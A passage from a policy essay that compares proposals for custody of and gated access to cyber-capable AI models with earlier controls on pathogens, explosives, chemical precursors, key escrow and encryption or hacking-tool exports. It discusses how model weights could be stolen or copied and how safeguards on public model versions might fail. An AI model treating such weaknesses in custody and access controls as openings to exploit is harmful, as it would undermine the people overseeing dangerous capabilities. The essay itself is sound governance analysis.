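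In the terms used for AI custodians, two governments store and operate the virus while an international body acts as gatekeeper and auditor. The gatekeeper isn't fully independent of the holders, because the CDC and VECTOR each have a permanent representative on the committee. Some of the other members work for government agencies, although they all serve in a personal capacity. The holders' experts should be consulted because they know the collections best, but that doesn't clearly justify giving them seats.

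WHO also depends on the holders to let its inspectors in. Its member states decided in 2007 that WHO should inspect every two years and publish the reports with sensitive details removed. The dates in WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* show that inspections in Russia fell far behind this schedule. Inspectors left VECTOR on 2 February 2019 and did not return until October 2023, four years and eight months later. The Covid-19 pandemic caused the first postponement, and WHO then postponed the visit again, from December 2021, because it could not be sure inspectors would be available. In September 2019, four years before the inspectors returned, a gas explosion at VECTOR injured a worker. The centre said there were no pathogens in the room.

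The American repository faced a different difficulty when the United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). WHO's inspectors still visited the CDC from 27 April to 1 May. They found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a plan to deal with smaller points (WHO, 2026). The arrangement therefore survived a political break that could easily have ended it, but WHO could not have forced the CDC to admit its inspectors. WHO also accepts no liability for what it inspects, and its 2017 report on the CDC says that it "places no responsibility on the WHO".

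Smallpox stocks were unusually easy to give up, because most countries had little use for the virus after eradication and the vaccine contains a different virus. An AI developer asked to give up a restricted model, by contrast, would lose a product that customers want to buy. Even with smallpox, governments have argued since the 1990s about destroying the last two collections. In 2024 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, endorsed keeping them, and it plans to review the question in 2029 or sooner.

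Guarding the smallpox stocks may also matter less over time. The National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, warned in 2024 that advances in genetics raise the possibility of someone deliberately recreating the virus. A Canadian team had already described in a 2018 paper how it rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. WHO limits how much smallpox DNA other laboratories may have, but the full genetic sequence has been public since the 1990s. The smallpox repositories cannot stop someone from making the virus independently, just as an AI custodian cannot stop rivals from building equally capable models.

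### What laboratories forgot and what they posted

On 1 July 2014, Food and Drug Administration staff clearing out a cold-storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six sealed vials of freeze-dried variola that apparently dated from the 1950s. The CDC grew live virus from two of them. The room belonged to neither of the authorised repositories, and nobody had known the vials were there, despite the international consolidation of stocks and more than a decade of compulsory American registration.

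Registration covers only stocks that somebody knows about. Inspectors checking a laboratory's list may not find a box that is missing from it. American officials have since proposed a separate form for reporting discoveries like the one in Bethesda, which should at least make the finder's duty clear. Such discoveries can also be false alarms. Vials labelled "smallpox" found in a Pennsylvania freezer in 2021 turned out to contain the virus used in the smallpox vaccine.

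The anthrax shipments disclosed in May 2015 had a different cause. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, supplied anthrax spores for developing detectors and tests. It irradiated the spores to kill them and shipped them as harmless material, exempt from the select agent rules. But some spores survived, and a Maryland company grew bacteria from one sample. The Defense Department then traced more than ten years of shipments to laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. A review of Dugway's remaining batches found live spores in about half. Nobody fell ill, though some workers took antibiotics as a precaution.

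Dugway had tested its samples after irradiation, but it used so little of each one that the tests could miss a few surviving spores. The Army also had not reliably established how much radiation was needed to kill them. A year earlier the CDC had made a similar mistake and potentially exposed dozens of its own staff. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported 21 cases of incomplete inactivation between 2003 and 2015, of which the programme had initially identified only ten. New rules in 2017 required laboratories to validate their methods and keep a certificate for each batch they declared harmless.

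AI developers rely on a similar declaration when they release a public version of a restricted model. The public Claude Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and if those fail, many people already have access to the model. The 2015 case suggests that someone other than the developer should test the safeguards before release, with tests sensitive enough to find rare failures. Hosted models are easier to withdraw than pathogens, because a developer can switch off a model from one place, whereas the Army had to trace every parcel.

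Equipment is another weak point. *US government sold off old lab equipment despite biosecurity risk* (Cathell, 2026) reports that federal agencies sold used or surplus laboratory equipment that the government classed as a high-risk export. CIDRAP's headline, *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to 'severe bioterrorism threat'*, quotes a report's description of the danger. The Select Agent Program regulates organisms and toxins, so an agency can comply with it and still sell a machine that helps someone grow them. An AI custodian would have to be stricter about surplus equipment, because an old server might still contain the weights.

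### Research policy after May 2025

Possession rules don't determine which experiments scientists should do. A laboratory permitted to hold a virus could still propose making it spread more easily, which is one form of gain-of-function research. The US has mostly controlled such work through conditions on federal grants. A broader policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, other countries of concern, and countries without adequate oversight. It also suspended such federally funded research in the United States until the White House had a new policy. Officials had 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. An institution that breaks the new rules could lose federal research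 funding for up to five years.

The 120 days ended in September 2025 without a replacement. The National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American medical research, had already told grant holders to identify affected projects, with only a broad definition of "dangerous" to work from. The order also required a strategy for governing research without federal funding, which grant conditions do not cover. The Select Agent Program continued throughout because it rests on an act of Congress. A president can change how the program is administered but cannot abolish the registration requirement without Congress, which gives it an advantage over both the grant policy and the voluntary framework for testing AI models.

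### Explosives: licences, magazines and stock books

In the United States, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses companies that make, import or sell explosives. A company that only uses them, such as a quarry or a demolition firm, needs a permit. An occasional user can get a limited permit for up to six purchases a year within its home state. Until the Safe Explosives Act of 2002 took effect in 2003, someone could often buy explosives without a federal permit if the sale stayed inside one state.

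ATF checks the people who run the business and the employees who handle explosives. As with pathogens, the law bars possession by people with serious convictions, fugitives, users of illegal drugs and several other groups. These bans apply everywhere, so a barred person whom one dealer turns away cannot lawfully buy from another. By contrast, a user whom Anthropic rejects can still apply to OpenAI.

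The holder must keep explosives in a magazine, a secure store built to a set standard. A permanent magazine for high explosives such as dynamite has to resist bullets, fire, weather and theft. ATF sets minimum distances between a magazine and houses, roads and other magazines, and the minimum distance increases with the amount stored. Detonators must go in a separate magazine from the explosives they set off. At a work site, a crew can keep a day's supply in a small locked box, but someone must stay with it and the crew must return what is left to a proper magazine.

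Most of the record-keeping is ordinary stock control. For each magazine, the holder records what comes in, goes out and remains by the end of the next business day. The holder also inspects each magazine for signs of a break-in at least every seven days and counts the whole stock at least once a year. Manufacturers mark their products with the place, date and shift of production, so investigators can trace an unexploded stick to a batch and then to a buyer. Anyone who discovers a theft or loss must report it to ATF and the local police within 24 hours. ATF inspectors generally visit at least every three years and check the records against the stock.

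Inventories work better for explosives than for vials of pathogens because explosives don't multiply and a blast uses them up. If a quarry received 500 cartridges, fired 420 and has 60 left, then 20 are missing. The quarry's foreman could hide a small theft by recording more cartridges in a blast than he fired, but he couldn't steal any without reducing the number in the magazine.

The licensing rules have exceptions. Sport shooters may buy up to 50 pounds of commercially made black powder for antique guns without a permit. The armed forces manage their stockpiles under separate rules. The law also places few restrictions on the ordinary chemicals people can use to make explosives at home.

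### Ordinary chemicals and the EU's 2019 rules

The Oklahoma City bomb killed 168 people in 1995. Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols built it mainly from racing fuel and from fertiliser they had bought at a farm shop. They also stole detonators and commercial explosives from a quarry in Kansas. A padlock on one of the quarry's magazines did not prevent the theft, but investigators later matched it to a drill bit from Nichols's house, which helped to convict him.

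In 2007, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser in that bomb. The department proposed rules in 2011 but never completed them. The European Union has gone further with Regulation 2019/1148, in force since February 2021, which divides explosive precursors (chemicals that can be made into explosives) into two groups.

Members of the public may not buy or possess a restricted precursor above a set concentration. For hydrogen peroxide, which people use to bleach hair and disinfect surfaces, the limit is 12%. Member states may license individuals to possess stronger solutions of some chemicals, up to a second limit, if they show a legitimate need and pass checks that include their criminal record. Professional users, including farmers, need no licence, but the seller must check their identity, trade and intended use of the chemical,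 and keep that information for 18 months.

Acetone and other common chemicals in the second group remain on open sale, but companies must watch for suspicious purchases. A customer might refuse to say what the product is for, order an amount that makes no sense for their business, or insist on paying cash for a large order. The seller must report a suspicious transaction or a significant theft to a national contact point within 24 hours. Online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions.

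Professional status is still the easy way around these rules. Anders Breivik, who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011, rented a farm and bought tonnes of fertiliser as a farmer. Norway's customs service had passed his name to the security service after he made a small chemical purchase abroad, but nobody investigated him. Under the EU's present rules, there might have been more reports about him, but sellers might equally have accepted his farm as a legitimate business.

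### Markers in plastic explosives

Plastic explosives are mouldable and give off little vapour, which made them hard for dogs and detectors to find. In December 1988 a bomb containing the plastic explosive Semtex destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. Governments responded with the Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection, signed in Montreal in 1991 and in force since 1998. More than 150 countries have joined.

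Each member must stop factories from making plastic explosives without a chemical marker, and keep unmarked explosives from entering or leaving its territory. Manufacturers can choose the marker from a short list of substances that evaporate slowly through the explosive and its wrapping, so that dogs and vapour detectors can detect them. The military and police had 15 years to destroy, use up or mark their existing stocks, and other owners had three.

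The marker shows that a bag contains plastic explosive but doesn't identify who made or bought it. A few countries have considered adding coded particles that survive a blast and identify the batch, and Switzerland requires them. American manufacturers have resisted them over cost and safety concerns. Neither method helps against a bomb-maker who mixes household chemicals, since he has no reason to add either.

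### Whether the rules reduce misuse

Nobody has run a good experiment on these rules, and one would be hard to design because pathogen attacks are so rare that decades could pass without an attack even under a useless licensing scheme. No registered American laboratory is known to have been the source of a deliberate attack since the possession rules took effect. But people who sent ricin through the post in 2013 made it from castor beans, which anyone can grow, so they didn't need licensed stocks. The programme's record is consistent with either a strong deterrent or a threat that was small to begin with.

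The evidence on costs is better. In a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues examined research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 law. The number of papers and researchers grew, and work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. However, each paper cost two to five times as much research funding as before. Some of this rise probably came from the sudden increase in biodefence money after 2001, which also paid for new buildings and long projects. Still, strict security would probably make each piece of a custodian's defensive work considerably more expensive.

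The case of Khalid Aldawsari shows how the rules can help. In 2011 Aldawsari, a student in Texas, ordered a chemical he needed for a bomb. The supplier and a freight company both found the order suspicious and contacted the authorities. The FBI arrested him, and a court sentenced him to life in prison. Those reports were voluntary, but the EU now requires reports of this kind. The cases that become public are mostly ones in which a seller noticed something, so they are little help in estimating how many cases sellers miss.

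The broader evidence is hard to interpret because attackers can switch to other materials. When the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted concentrated ammonium nitrate in 1972, the IRA learned to use a weaker fertiliser. That took more work and gave poorer material, but its bombs still killed people for another quarter of a century. The bombers who attacked Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 used homemade explosives, after an earlier version of the EU's precursor rules had come into force. They may have done so because controls had made commercial and military explosives hard to get, but the precursor rules of the time were not enough to stop a determined group.

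The case for licensing is strongest where the restricted material is much more effective than the alternatives and hard to make. Military plastic explosive fits that description better than fertiliser does. A restricted AI model might fit it for the months before an equivalent becomes freely available. After that, the licence would mostly burden people who obey the law.

### Physical stocks compared with AI

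Model weights are more like pathogens than dynamite because they can be multiplied without using up the original. But growing bacteria takes skill, equipment and time, and a culture can die or mutate, whereas a copied file is identical to the original and keeps indefinitely. Hosted access, which lets customers use a model while the host keeps the weights and monitors each use, has no physical equivalent.

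| Feature | Pathogens | Explosives | Model weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable stock | Vials, but not the organisms in them | Yes, by item or weight | Authorised copies only | No stock, but the operator can count users and requests |
| Ease of copying | Possible with skill and equipment | Impossible; someone has to make more | Easy for anyone who can read the files | Users can't copy the model, but can keep its answers |
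| Detectability | Poor outside a laboratory | Good for marked explosives, worse for homemade ones | Very poor for a stored file; running it needs powerful computers | Good, if the operator keeps records |
| Legitimate users | 8,902 cleared people in the US in 2024 | Roughly 10,000 US licences and permits | Developers, cloud companies and perhaps a custodian | Possibly hundreds of thousands |
| Does use destroy it? | Usually not, since it can regrow | Yes | No | No |

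The rules for holding pathogens would work well for model weights. A government could require everyone who holds a restricted model's weights to register each site and name a responsible official. It could also vet everyone able to copy the files, require approval before the files move to another site, and inspect the sites. This seems affordable because so few organisations need the weights themselves. The Select Agent Program oversees 230 institutions, and far fewer companies have weights as capable as those of Mythos 5. Prompt reporting of thefts matters even more for weights than for pathogens, because a thief can make more copies within hours.

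An inspector would learn almost nothing from a stock count of model files, because a thief would copy them and leave the originals in place. She would instead have to examine records of who opened the files and how much data left the building, and she would need a way to confirm that nobody had altered those records. The smallpox committee's approach to projects is easier to adopt. Researchers have to show that a safer virus won't do before they work with variola, and a custodian could ask for evidence that a weaker model won't do before it copies a stronger one to a new site.

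For hosted access, the EU's precursor rules are a better model than the Select Agent Program. A chemical seller deals with many ordinary customers and cannot inspect their premises, so it checks who they are and what they want, keeps a record and reports anything suspicious. Anthropic and OpenAI already make similar checks when they vet users, but they have no national contact point where someone could notice that a person refused by one company had opened an account with another. ATF's bans go further, because they apply to a person at every dealer. Similar bans for AI would need a proper appeal process, since a mistake would shut someone out of every restricted model instead of one.

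It would be hard to extend inspections to users of hosted access. The Select Agent Program made 196 visits to 230 institutions in 2024. At the same rate, 200,000 organisations would need about 170,000 visits a year. A custodian could inspect the few customers with the most dangerous permissions and rely on logs for the rest. In one respect, logs are better than anything ATF has, because the operator of a model can watch the work as it happens, while an explosives dealer can't see what a quarry does with a cartridge after the sale.

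Some rules for explosives do not carry over to model weights. Minimum storage distances protect neighbours from an accidental blast, a risk that stored weights don't pose. Surrendering or destroying a stock of explosives is convincing evidence that the holder no longer has it, but a company that deletes its weights in front of an inspector may have kept another copy. Chemical markers help detectors find explosives. A developer can hide a recognisable pattern in a model's weights, which might help investigators prove where a stolen copy came from once they have it. But an airport detector could not pick up that pattern, and a thief can send the file abroad without passing through an airport.

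## Encryption and hacking tools: key escrow and export controls

Encryption keys and hacking tools are files that thieves can copy as easily as model weights. The US government has tried to control both. In 1993 it proposed key escrow for a new kind of secure telephone, under which third parties would keep a copy of every device's key and release it only under set conditions. It also restricted exports of encryption software, which it at first treated as a weapon, and later exports of hacking tools.

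### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls to anyone with a similar device. According to Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who worked for AT&T at the time, officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps (*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, 2011). The National Security Agency hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it by agreeing to buy many of the new devices at over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model.

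The chip's cipher, Skipjack, used an 80-bit key, compared with 56 bits for the usual standard. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so Skipjack had about 17 million times as many. The NSA kept the design secret so that nobody could use the cipher without the escrow feature.

The two telephones agreed on a temporary key for each call, and each telephone's chip had a permanent "unit key" set at the factory. Before the conversation started, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the unit key. Police with the right equipment could read the serial number, but they needed the unit key to recover the temporary key and listen to the call. One party's unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of the call, as well as any recordings of earlier calls on that device.

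### Splitting and joining the keys

The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named as escrow agents the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division. Each agent held one of two components for each chip.

To split the 80-digit key between the two agents, a computer generated a random number as long as the key and compared it with the key digit by digit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. One agent got the random number and the other got the resulting number. For example, if the key was 1011 and the random number was 0110, the second agent got 1101. Either number alone is compatible with every possible key, so it doesn't help its holder guess the key. If each agent had received 40 of the key's digits instead, a dishonest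 agent would have had only 40 left to guess.

Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe how the agents guarded the components in 1994. Smid managed the programme, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. An officer from each agent had to be in a secure room while a contractor programmed the chips. If either officer stepped out, everyone had to leave, and only the two officers together could unlock the room again. The officers carried the encrypted components away on floppy disks in tamper-evident packages and stored them in safes that only two people together could open.

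To get a key, police had to send both escrow agents a written request that identified the investigators, the chip, the legal authority for the wiretap and its duration. A government lawyer had to confirm that the wiretap was lawful. Two officers from each agent then carried disks to where police were monitoring the line and loaded them into a special computer, which joined the key components without displaying the key. The escrow agents did not have such a computer. Police had to erase the key by the end of the authorised period.

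These arrangements were careful but untested in practice, because the agents had not yet released any keys for an investigation. They were also slow. The designers planned to send the components electronically so that police could start listening within two hours of a valid request.

### Why buyers refused it

The two agents were separate offices of the same government. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) points out that both ultimately answered to the president. The Treasury could also conduct some wiretaps, which gave it a conflict of interest. Splitting the keys therefore protected people better against a dishonest clerk than against an improper order from the White House. The published procedures set no specific penalties for an agent who broke them, and under them a breach would not be grounds for excluding wiretap evidence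 from a trial.

The National Research Council thought the best argument for government escrow agents was that voters can replace a government that misbehaves. Officials evidently saw some merit in the objections, because NIST told the Senate they were looking for possible escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments.

Clipper also offered users little in return for the risk. An ordinary escrow agent holds property for the benefit of the people who deposit it, but someone who bought a Clipper telephone could not get a copy of the key. When the government asked for comments, 213 individuals, 19 industry organisations and seven federal organisations complained that it had not disclosed the details of the escrow system, according to NIST (1994). The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard anyway. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy it, since American agencies would hold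 their keys and had announced that they could listen. The National Research Council thought foreign governments were very unlikely to use it for secure communications.

In 1994 Blaze showed that a user could use Clipper's strong encryption while making the escrow feature useless to the police. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* replied that the technique did not expose anyone's conversations and was impractical for telephone calls. It added that people who wanted to avoid police access could more easily use a different product. They could, and this was a serious weakness of the plan. The government answered that careless criminals would use whatever was convenient, so escrow would still catch some of them if it became common.

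The Clipper chip never came into wide use. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure telephone devices, including models without the chip. Blaze thinks the government's plan would have failed even without the flaw he found. Software could encrypt messages at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required a special chip. The government tried other forms of escrow, but gave up in 2000 under pressure from industry and some allies.

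In 1992, an FBI unit warned that within three years police might be able to understand no more than 40% of wiretapped communications. Blaze notes that police encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the official report for 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. The problem did grow, but later than the FBI unit had warned. In 2019, state authorities reported more than 300 wiretaps that they could not decipher.

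### The danger of a store of keys

In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), Abelson, Anderson, Blaze, Schneier and colleagues argued against this kind of government access on technical grounds. They said an escrow agent has to hold highly sensitive keys and keep them always available. A dishonest employee could leak the keys, and an incompetent agent could lose them to hackers. A universal system would also involve so many agents, products and users that mistakes would be hard to avoid.

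Most of the same people returned to the subject in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), when British and American leaders again asked for access to encrypted messages. They argued that such access had become more dangerous because society depended more on computer networks. Many services had begun deleting temporary keys right after use, so that a later theft would not expose old messages. Guaranteed police access would reverse that improvement. It would also require developers worldwide to add complicated access features, each of which might create new flaws.

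Abelson and colleagues' third objection was that a store of keys attracts attackers. They cited a case in which Chinese agents broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which of their people the Americans were watching. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or divide them among several holders, but police wanted access too quickly for that. Clipper had faced the same conflict when its designers wanted to replace four officers carrying disks with an electronic system that worked in two hours.

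The National Research Council had considered the same danger and was less certain. A few large agents would be tempting targets, but each could afford better protection than a small agent could. A well-funded agent might guard a key better than its owner did. That is plausible when the owner is a small company with no security staff, but less so when a new AI custodian is guarding a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, which already have strong reasons and plenty of money to protect it.

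### How far the argument applies to AI

Unlike a key escrow agent, a custodian of model weights would not hold the keys to other people's conversations. Someone who stole the weights would have a tool but would still have to use it against somebody. Custody would also not require every software company to add an access feature to its products, so the objection that key escrow is too complex mostly does not apply.

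The objection about attractive targets still applies, because a licensed copy gives thieves a second place to attack, and a custodian with full custody of several developers' best models would be a more valuable target than any one of the developers. A custodian that only used hosted access would hold no weights that could be stolen.

Any custodian that repaired software would still collect secrets, including clients' code and descriptions of unfixed flaws. The argument about escrow applies to these secrets almost unchanged, and thieves have already stolen exploits from governments. The custodian could reduce the danger by deleting code and working exploits as soon as it no longer needed them, much as a messaging service deletes old keys.

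The custodian could use split control to protect stored weights, encrypting them and dividing the key so that nobody could open the files alone. The National Research Council describes a general version in which the key has *n* components and any *k* of them are enough to recover it. One way to do this uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the number where a line crosses the vertical axis, and five organisations each know a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two can work out the key, but one alone cannot, because a line through its point could cross the axis anywhere. Curves with more bends can require three or more organisations.

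The choice of *k* affects how easily a key can be lost or stolen. Clipper required both of its two key components, so losing either made the key unrecoverable, which is why each agent kept backups. If any three of five components were enough, the key would survive the loss of any two, and a thief would have to steal from three organisations.

But a model is harder to keep divided than a telephone key. Clipper's unit key had to be whole only during a wiretap, while the computers running a hosted model normally have access to all its weights for as long as the service operates. Splitting the key that encrypts stored weights would protect backups and shipments to other sites, but it would not protect a running model from someone who had taken over its computers. For the live service, it would make more sense to require two organisations to approve dangerous actions, such as exporting the weights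 or removing a safeguard. Unlike the two Clipper agents, these organisations should not have the same boss. Approval would also have to be quick enough for emergencies without becoming automatic.

Users would have to trust the custodian as well. A water company that sent in its software would get it repaired, which is a greater benefit than Clipper offered its users. But if the custodian were an American government laboratory, a foreign company would have much the same doubts as a foreign buyer of a Clipper telephone. It would want to know who could order the laboratory to hand over the company's code, and whether the company would find out.

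### Encryption exports and the Bernstein case

Export rules gave the US government its main leverage over encryption in the 1990s. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but a company that wanted to export a product with strong encryption needed a licence from the State Department under the rules for weapons. Many companies preferred to sell one product worldwide, so the controls also discouraged strong encryption inside the United States.

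To comply with export rules, some companies sold two versions of their software. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys in the United States but only 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days. The rules also led to strange distinctions. In 1994 the State Department decided that Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* could leave the country freely, but a disk containing source code from the book could not.

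Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. The government said it was regulating what the program did, not the ideas in it. Bernstein argued that programmers use source code to communicate with one another, so the First Amendment protected it as speech. A federal judge agreed in 1996. In 1999 two of the three judges on an appeals panel also sided with him, because the rules let officials stop publication without clear limits on their discretion or adequate court review. The third judge thought encryption code was mainly a way to make a computer do something.

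Bernstein's victory was less complete than people often claim. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The suit ended in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining restrictions against Bernstein's work. In *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide that every export restriction was invalid.

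These cases give AI companies only limited help. Nobody can read billions of model weights the way a programmer can read and learn from source code, and the Bernstein panel expressly did not rule on machine-readable code. A researcher stopped from publishing a scaffold or a paper about one would have a stronger claim than a company stopped from releasing weights. The panel's concern about unlimited official discretion could still matter to a court reviewing a future licensing scheme.

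The United States loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. For a time, companies could export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to develop a form of key recovery. In January 2000 the department let companies export most retail encryption products, whatever their strength, after a technical review.

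Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's export control list, but most ordinary products no longer need an individual licence. Depending on the product, a company may have to classify it, report it each year or submit it for review before selling it abroad. Some sales of sensitive equipment to foreign governments still require a licence, and sanctions block many sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea. Anyone can publish encryption source code, but they must notify the government if the code is for a non-standard cipher.

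Meanwhile, foreign developers had produced their own strong encryption. Two programmers in Australia wrote SSLeay, free software that developed into OpenSSL and came to protect much of the web. In October 2000 the US government chose a cipher designed by two Belgians as its new standard. Export controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption, but they also left behind weak "export" versions that some software still accepted. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites and browsers to use these versions, 15 years after a change in the rules had made them largely unnecessary.

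An advanced AI model is much harder to replace than a cipher, which a few people can design and anyone can copy from a book. Controls on AI could therefore delay the spread of the technology for longer. However, foreign customers who stop trusting American suppliers may turn to suppliers elsewhere, even for a weaker model, as they had reason to do with encryption.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

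The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, 42 since 2017, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods subject to export controls. The lists have no legal force until members put them into their own laws. In 2013 the group added certain tools for breaking into computers to the lists, after European companies sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

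The members defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. The definition covers spyware and many exploits. The members controlled products specially designed to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control intrusion software itself, so a person with spyware on her phone would not need a licence to take the phone across a border.

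Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on knowledge. Suppose an American finds a flaw like the one in FreeBSD and wants to explain it to a maintainer in Germany. The maintainer needs to know how an attacker could use the flaw, but that explanation may also count as technology for developing intrusion software. Even a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same American office could be an export. Companies also worried about their penetration-testing tools, which create and deliver exploits for legitimate customers.

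The US proposed its version of the controls in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with a general policy of refusing licences for products that included or supported zero-day exploits. The proposal drew more than 260 comments, nearly all critical. Google said it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences. Later that year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of uncertainty about Japan's version of the controls. The US government dropped the proposal and went back to the other members to negotiate changes.

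In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, and analysing it with them. Cyber incident response covers exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. The members also excluded ordinary software-update systems and limited the control on operating tools to those for "command and control" of intrusion software. A researcher could now send the German maintainer an explanation without a licence, but the exemption did not cover selling the same knowledge to a broker.

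The controls have had mixed results against spyware. Italy granted the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and revoked it only in 2016. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher companies with selling spyware to Turkey without permission. The licence requirement gave the German prosecutors grounds for charges, but it achieves little when the licensing authority approves the sales, as in Italy.

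### The American rule of 2021

The Commerce Department published a new rule in October 2021. It took effect in March 2022, and the department issued a revised version that May. On paper, someone exporting a controlled hacking tool needs a licence for every country except Canada. In practice, an exception named Authorized Cybersecurity Exports permits most of these exports without one. The main limits depend on who receives the tool:

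| Recipient | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| Companies and individuals in most countries | Yes |
| Governments on a long list of countries, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | No, apart from limited exceptions for a few governments |
| Companies and individuals in China, Russia and some other countries | Only in certain cases, such as vulnerability disclosure, incident response, or exports to banks, insurers, civilian hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies |
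| Anyone in countries such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea | No |
| Anyone the exporter knows, or has reason to know, will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission | No |

An exporter that does not qualify for the exception can still apply for a licence. The rule generally does not cover publicly available software and technology, or technical information that researchers exchange for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The government can also restrict a particular company, as it did in November 2021 with the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group after finding that NSO had supplied tools to foreign governments that used them maliciously. American suppliers now need a licence to send NSO any goods, software or technology subject to the export rules, including ordinary items.

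The European Union uses a similar list. Since 2021, an authority has also been able to require a licence for surveillance technology that is not on the list if it may contribute to internal repression or serious human-rights violations.

### Definitions that catch defenders

The intrusion-software rules don't fit AI models well. A general-purpose model such as Mythos 5 can create an exploit, but Anthropic did not specially design it for that, so the control on tools for creating intrusion software probably doesn't cover it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is closer to what the control describes because OpenAI trained it for security work. A rule based on purpose would miss the general-purpose model, which may be just as dangerous. A rule based on ability would cover it, but would also cover the models that ordinary programmers use to fix their software.

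The 2017 changes suggest a way to limit the damage from a broad definition. It is easier to check whether a researcher sent a report to the software's maintainers than to judge her intentions. A custodian could let clients receive repairs and send flaw reports to maintainers without approval, but require approval before anyone took an exploit elsewhere. The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models made no such distinction at first, so it cut off foreign defenders along with everyone else.

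## Access rules for a custodian

Differential access means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a capability than everyone else. It can be as loose as a free download with training for hospitals, or as strict as letting only a few specialists use the capability in a locked room. A custodian would have to choose how tightly to restrict the capability it holds, then decide whether to approve each applicant.

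### Promote, manage or deny

A June 2025 framework for AI developers describes three approaches to access. Under the most open, "promote access", the developer releases a model to everyone or helps defenders adopt it with discounts, higher usage limits or technical support. This approach suits models that add little to what attackers can already get. Researchers and small companies can experiment freely, but criminals can too, often without being monitored.

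Under "manage access", people get different permissions depending on who they are. In the framework's example, major operating-system makers and security companies can use almost everything. Smaller security firms and researchers can get a demonstration exploit but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets a version that blocks dual-use requests. This adds paperwork and delay, and widens the gap between organisations that have staff to fill in applications and those that don't.

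A "deny by default" rule gives access to only a handful of users. It is meant for a model that would give a poorly funded criminal the abilities of a national intelligence service. Under this rule, the operator could still tell software makers about flaws the model finds, or stage realistic attacks on a defender's network and share what it learned. The danger of the rule is an "offensive overhang", in which foreign governments build or steal a similar model before most defenders have had a chance to prepare.

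The choice depends on the model's capability, the defender and the goal. The framework uses AISI's capability scale, which runs from 0, for no cyber skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. A developer should go by the model's highest score, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another counts as a 5. Defenders differ in "criticality", which is how much other people depend on them, and in "maturity", which covers their own security and their ability to use the model. Critical organisations come first, whether they are as well protected as Apple or as stretched as many energy companies. Skilled outsiders such as independent researchers come next. The goal has to be specific, because almost any programmer could help with a goal as broad as "reducing security flaws in open-source software".

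The strongest models of late 2026 would probably fall under "deny by default" if judged by the capability test alone. But the framework also lets developers consider safeguards, which can differ between users of the same underlying model, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A custodian would therefore do better to choose an approach for each set of permissions than for each model.

### From application to renewal

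The framework suggests that a third party could run admissions, particularly when an applicant competes with the developer. Suppose a custodian does this, and a five-person security firm applies to test a hospital's network. The custodian could handle the application in seven steps.

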